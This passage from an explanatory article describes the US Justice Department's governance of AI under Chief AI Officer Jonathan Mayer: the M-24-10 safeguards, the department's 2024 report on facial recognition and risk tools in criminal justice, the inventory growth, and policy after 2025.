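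The department would also test the software in conditions similar to the marshals' actual use. For example, testers could submit photographs of people whose identities they knew, count the false matches and compare the error rates for different racial groups. If the results showed a risk of unlawful discrimination that the department couldn't adequately reduce, it would have to stop using the tool to make decisions. An official who had not helped develop the system would check the assessment and the test results. Monaco had promised in February that the department would "rigorously stress test" any AI it wanted to use to help identify a suspect.

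If the tool lacked one of the safeguards, Mayer could waive that requirement, but only if he found that meeting it would increase the overall risk to rights or safety, or would create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The second ground is broad, and a law enforcement agency could invoke it often. The Department of Justice said it intended to make "minimal use" of waivers, but it had set no criteria of its own for granting them. Without a waiver, Mayer would suspend a tool that was not yet in use and terminate one that was, using the department's existing procedures for stopping technology that broke its privacy or computing rules.

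### What the department had done by January 2025

The department carried out the early steps of this process. All 42 of its components responded when it asked them to report their uses of AI, according to the department's *AI Inventory* web page, updated on 21 January 2025. Representatives from the board and a working group then reviewed the reports with Mayer. They also sorted the uses, since the *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) classes just over half of them as rights-impacting or safety-impacting.

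There is much less evidence that the later steps took place. On the inventory page, the department described further information about how it was reducing the risks as still "forthcoming". The page doesn't mention any tool that Mayer had suspended or terminated.

M-24-10 gave agencies until 1 December 2024 to put the safeguards in place or stop using the AI. Agencies could ask the budget office for one extension of up to a year for each use that could not feasibly comply by then. The Department of Justice expected to need extensions. In 2024 it aimed to complete impact assessments only for the uses it considered most important, and to try out its testing on some of them. It planned to assess and test all the others in 2025, so much of the work would fall after the 12 months Mayer had committed to.

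The department's new AI strategy was not due until March 2025. Its existing one dated from 2020, and in November 2024 the department's inspector general criticised it for not having updated the strategy, FedScoop reported.

### What limited his authority

Most of the department's AI systems were commercial products, and it generally had no access to their code, models or data. M-24-10 took this into account. If a company would not let the department inspect its facial recognition software, the department could still submit photographs and study the results. The department would have to rely on the company's description of the faces used to train the software.

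Undisclosed AI was harder to deal with because the review process depended heavily on components reporting their own uses of AI, and they could not report a use they didn't know about. FBI staff told auditors that companies may build AI into their products without saying so, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the DEA’s and FBI’s Efforts to Integrate Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

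The department also needed people who could do the testing. Mayer led a new team of technologists in the Office of Legal Policy, which advised officials across the department. It was seeking new hiring powers, trying to simplify the existing ones and surveying the department's technical skills. Some parts of the department were doing their own hiring. The Civil Rights Division, for instance, had appointed Laura Edelson as its first chief technologist, to work on discrimination involving AI.

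According to the compliance plan, limited resources and hiring rules were holding this effort back. Mayer told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that recruiting and keeping technical staff was the department's biggest challenge in adopting AI. He said it paid far less than similar private-sector jobs. He explained that government can attract lawyers by offering experience they couldn't get elsewhere, but everyday computing work is much the same everywhere. He also thought the department was partly responsible because it had not used its existing legal powers. Other agencies had used theirs to create a separate pay scale for cybersecurity staff.

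His authority over the FBI was less certain. M-24-10 exempted intelligence agencies from its safeguards, and FBI officials told the auditors that the whole bureau counted as one. Read literally, the exemption could have covered a facial recognition tool that the FBI used in an ordinary criminal case. The exemption may have mattered less in practice, since the officials said the bureau's policies applied to all its uses of AI and met the strictest standard. Under the compliance plan, which made no exception for the FBI, a component's own reviews could not replace the department's.

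The FBI had its own Chief AI Officer and, since 2021, an AI Ethics Council that voted on proposed uses of AI. In 2024 the FBI paused the council's reviews, except in urgent cases, because M-24-10 and other new guidance had changed the rules. That July, 17 proposals had been waiting an average of 173 days. Before the pause, the council had taken an average of 40 days to approve a proposal.

Mayer's superiors could also overrule him. The Department of Justice subjected his decisions, and the board's, to its normal chain of command. It cited the statute that gives the Attorney General authority over the department's work and the regulation that lets the Deputy Attorney General exercise that authority. M-24-10 barred Mayer from delegating his decisions, but it did not stop Garland or Monaco from reversing them. If the head of the FBI or the DEA had objected to losing a tool, Mayer would have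 needed Garland's or Monaco's support to enforce a termination order.

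## What did the department's AI programme produce, and what happened after he left?

Executive Order 14110 also required the Attorney General to report to the president on AI in the criminal justice system. The department sent Biden a first version in October 2024 and a more detailed 77-page version on 3 December. The Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Justice* (2024) drew on six round-table meetings that Monaco convened with police, campaign groups, companies and researchers. It names no individual author, so its opinions are the department's and not necessarily Mayer's.

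The advice was meant for police forces, courts and prisons across the country, but the department also described the report's general recommendations as goals for its own use of AI. The advice was not binding, and the department said the report was not government policy.

### Facial recognition and mistaken arrests

The first of the report's four subjects is identification and surveillance, where the department concentrated on facial recognition. To search a database, the software turns each face into a set of numbers, scores how similar the sets are and returns a list of candidates. The FBI's system covered more than 67 million arrest photographs.

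The technology had improved a great deal. In tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the best program in 2017 missed 22% of true matches. By 2024 programs commonly missed fewer than 1%, though with three times as many false matches allowed. But most of the test photographs were taken close up and in good light, and the department warned that the results might not hold for security camera footage.

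The department cited a US Commission on Civil Rights figure of seven publicly reported mistaken arrests linked to facial recognition, almost all of Black people. The figure is a minimum because it includes only cases that became public, and no one can calculate an error rate from it without knowing how many searches police made.

The department advised police to treat a facial recognition match only as a lead that needs other evidence to support it. It said a trained examiner, ideally from outside the case team, should check the candidates the software returns. Police could also hide the software's scores from the examiner, who might otherwise defer to them. The department was wary of commercial databases built from social media photographs, because people had shared the photographs for other purposes and the information attached to them was generally less reliable than government records.

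### Forensics, forecasts and the general advice

The second subject is forensic analysis, where laboratories already used AI to compare DNA and trace seized drugs. Experts could generally explain how these models reached their results, but more complex models might be harder to defend in court, according to *DOJ Report on AI in Criminal Justice* (2025), a summary by the Council on Criminal Justice, a policy research organisation.

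Predictive policing, the third subject, uses past data to forecast where crime will occur or who is likely to commit or suffer it. These forecasts can reinforce past policing patterns, because police who patrolled one neighbourhood more heavily probably recorded more crime there, and software trained on those records may send them back. Some police agencies had moved away from forecasts about individuals, citing their limited value and their effect on privacy and civil liberties. The department saw more promise in forecasts about places when police combined them with other ways of preventing crime.

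The fourth subject is risk assessment, in which courts and prisons use tools to estimate whether someone will, for example, miss a court date or reoffend. The department thought these tools could be more accurate than human judgement alone if officials used them properly. But a tool may perform badly if nobody has checked it against local data, and it may reproduce biases in past records. Fairness is also hard to measure, because a tool can be equally accurate for two groups by one measure but biased by another.

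The department's general advice was to ask first whether AI was needed, then have independent testers try the system under conditions similar to actual use and compare it with the existing method. In April 2024, the head of the department's computer crime section had asked the Copyright Office in a letter to protect independent researchers who test AI systems for bias.

A person should review the system's output, and AI should never be the sole basis for a high-impact decision such as an arrest or the length of a sentence. An agency that could not adequately reduce the risks should reconsider using the system, and dropping it had to be "a feasible option". The rule on human review is probably the easiest to satisfy formally, but a reviewer who routinely accepts the software's answer adds little protection. The department recommended training to counter this tendency.

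The report was non-binding, so police could ignore it. As one way to apply pressure, the department suggested that federal agencies require proper testing whenever they gave police money to buy facial recognition.

### Mayer's departure and the new rules

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which set a new policy of removing barriers to American leadership in AI. On 3 April the budget office replaced memorandum M-24-10 with M-25-21.

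The new memorandum kept much of the old structure. According to AGORA's *Memo 25-21*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, it told agencies to remove bureaucratic barriers while still prioritising governance and public trust. Each agency still had to appoint a Chief AI Officer, write an AI strategy and manage the risks of "high-impact" AI, a category that replaced rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI. Brookings, a policy research institute, noted that the memorandum also kept the inventories.

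Mayer left in "early 2025", according to GovCIO Media's *Who’s in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies*. The exact date is uncertain, but his 12-month commitment would have ended in late January, just after the change of administration.

It is also unclear who succeeded him. GovCIO Media's list, updated on 19 October 2026, gave the department's current Chief AI Officer as "Unknown". The post may have been filled at some point after he left, because in an April 2026 report on its data the department described working with its Chief AI Officer on the 2025 inventory, though it did not name the person.

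The department then advertised the job, with applications closing on 10 June 2026. The advertised role combined Mayer's two titles and kept most of his duties, including managing the risks of AI. Mayer had reported to the Deputy Attorney General, but the new officer would report to the head of the Office of Legal Policy "or as otherwise delegated", and so might have less direct access to the department's leaders. The Emerging Technology Board does not appear in the advertisement or the April report, so its status is uncertain.

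The department's latest AI announcements concern enforcement rather than its own use of AI. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US Justice Department sets up AI task force* that a new Super Intelligence Task Force would lead prosecutions and lawsuits involving AI, which Trump had told agencies to call "super intelligence". On 3 December 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) issued guidance for prosecutors on judging how well companies that develop or use AI comply with the law.

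### The overdue strategy

In November 2024, the inspector general criticised the department for still relying on a public AI strategy from 2020. He acknowledged that it had hired Mayer, but wrote that it "cannot afford to be reactive to the risks and consequences of AI". FedScoop's *Justice Department OIG calls out lack of an updated public AI strategy* also reports that a department spokesperson responded by pointing to its compliance plan and the March 2025 deadline for a new strategy.

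The spokesperson was right about the deadline, but the Department of Justice still had not finished the strategy long after it passed. In its April 2026 report, the department listed an AI strategy, a compliance plan and an interim AI policy among its unfinished documents, and it still linked to the old strategy. The budget office had told agencies to finish their compliance plans under M-25-21 by 30 September 2025, according to instructions reproduced by CSOSA (2025), the federal agency that supervises offenders in Washington. The department's plan appears to have been at least six months late.

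The Council on Foreign Relations, a policy research organisation, examined the department's uses of AI and found a fragmented strategy. The inspector general had found something similar in a narrower audit of the department's intelligence work. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *DOJ OIG Releases Report on DEA’s and FBI’s Efforts* (2024) describes the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration's intelligence office as being in the early stages of adopting AI. The DEA office had a single AI tool, accessed through another intelligence agency. The FBI and the DEA office could not meet 10 of the 15 legal requirements in the audit until the Director of National Intelligence acted, so some of the delay was outside their control. Both accepted all five of the inspector general's recommendations.

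Another policy begun in Mayer's time may also have stalled. In 2024 the department started writing rules for AI in the software its lawyers use to search and sort electronic evidence. John Haried, its electronic litigation director, left in December 2025 and wrote that the new leadership had disbanded the groups working on digital evidence in May 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-DOJ Official Says Trump Team Ditched Digital Litigation Focus* (2025) quotes him as saying that they "did not replace them with new or better ideas". Haried was criticising the leadership as he left, and his complaint was about digital evidence in general, so it doesn't establish what happened to the AI rules.

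### How much did the department's use of AI grow?

| Inventory | Uses listed | Uses needing extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 15 | Category not yet in use |
| 2024 | 241 | Just over half |
| 2025 | 315 | 114 (36%) |

On its inventory page, the Department of Justice described its 241 entries for 2024 as a 1,507% increase, which implies 15 entries for 2023. FedScoop's *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows* gives a figure of four uses "two years ago", which does not fit that percentage. A later Department of Justice report gives the 2024 total as 240, a negligible difference.

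Much of the sixteenfold rise in 2024 probably came from fuller reporting. The department issued a standard form that year, its leaders wrote to the head of every component, and staff held meetings to explain the questions. The department also used M-24-10's broad definition of AI, under which no system was too simple to count, so a statistical model that an office had used for years could appear on the list for the first time.

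The number of entries is also an imperfect measure of how much AI the department used. If several components used the same commercial product for the same purpose, the department could list it once. It also combined the entries for many of its evidence-searching tools.

The 31% rise in 2025 is better evidence of real growth, because the department had already surveyed all its components the year before. The FBI doubled its number of uses, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*, and the Civil Division went from one to 17. CDO Magazine's *AI Use at the US Department of Justice Increased 31% Last Year* (2026) reported that the department attributed the increase to growing collaboration to speed up AI adoption. Some of the increase could still reflect better reporting, and the published totals don't show how much.

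Only 188 of the 315 uses were active, and the others included pilots and systems the department was still developing or buying. About 62% of the deployed uses were for law enforcement. Across the government, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) counted 2,987 active uses at 29 agencies at the end of 2025, up from 1,684 a year earlier. That 77% increase is much larger than the department's 31%, although the department's figure includes uses that were not active.

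The share of uses needing extra safeguards fell from just over half to 36%. The category had changed under M-25-21, so the fall doesn't show that the department had turned to less sensitive uses.

### Objections from civil liberties groups

Several civil liberties groups criticised the 2025 inventory in interviews with FedScoop. Jacob Hoffman-Andrews, a technologist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, objected to prison software that predicts behaviour. The Bureau of Prisons uses one such tool to estimate whether new inmates will break the rules, which helps determine their security level. Other tools estimate whether prisoners will reoffend. Hoffman-Andrews argued that software can learn to be biased even when its designers try to prevent this, by using information that correlates with what it is supposed to ignore.

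He considered the idea of predicting whether individuals will commit crimes "fundamentally problematic". The department's 2024 report supports his concern about bias but not his general conclusion. Prison officials have to assign security levels with or without software, and their judgements can be biased too. The better test is whether a particular tool makes fewer or less harmful mistakes than officials would without it, which the inventory alone doesn't show.

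Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union was more concerned about surveillance. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives uses AI to find "atypical" routes and passenger movements in air travel data. Stanley said this would encourage conformity, since people could attract police attention merely by doing something unusual. He also pointed out that AI can search thousands of hours of video that no agency would pay people to watch. AI could therefore greatly extend surveillance even if the police gained no new legal powers.

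Facial recognition remained contentious. The Marshals Service uses Clearview AI, whose database contains billions of images copied from the internet. The department said that a match was only an investigative lead and that officers had to corroborate it before acting. This requirement follows the department's 2024 advice and should reduce the danger of mistaken arrests. But Clearview's database is the kind the department had warned about, and corroboration does not protect the privacy of the people in it. Will Owen of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project described the technology as part of a long history of "racist and xenophobic surveillance" in the United States.

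The marshals were also considering using Amazon's Rekognition software to check whether a new prisoner already had a record in their system. The department classed this use as high-impact but left every risk-management field blank. The software was not yet in use, so the blanks don't prove that the marshals skipped a required safeguard.

Hoffman-Andrews also said that if the department's prosecutors can use AI to find the most useful material in a mass of evidence, defendants may need a similar tool to find what could clear them. This matters most in criminal cases, but most of the growth in legal uses that FedScoop described was in the Civil Division, where the department's opponents are often companies that can afford such tools.

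### Return to Princeton

Mayer was an assistant professor when he joined the Justice Department and is now an associate professor at Princeton. Princeton's computer science department lists privacy, national security, criminal procedure, network management and online speech among his main subjects. It does not list AI separately, though AI is relevant to most of them.

In 2024 he spoke to the inspector general's auditors about AI, and his comments were about the difficulty of hiring technical staff. They don't show whether he agreed with the criminal justice report or what he thinks of the rules that replaced M-24-10.
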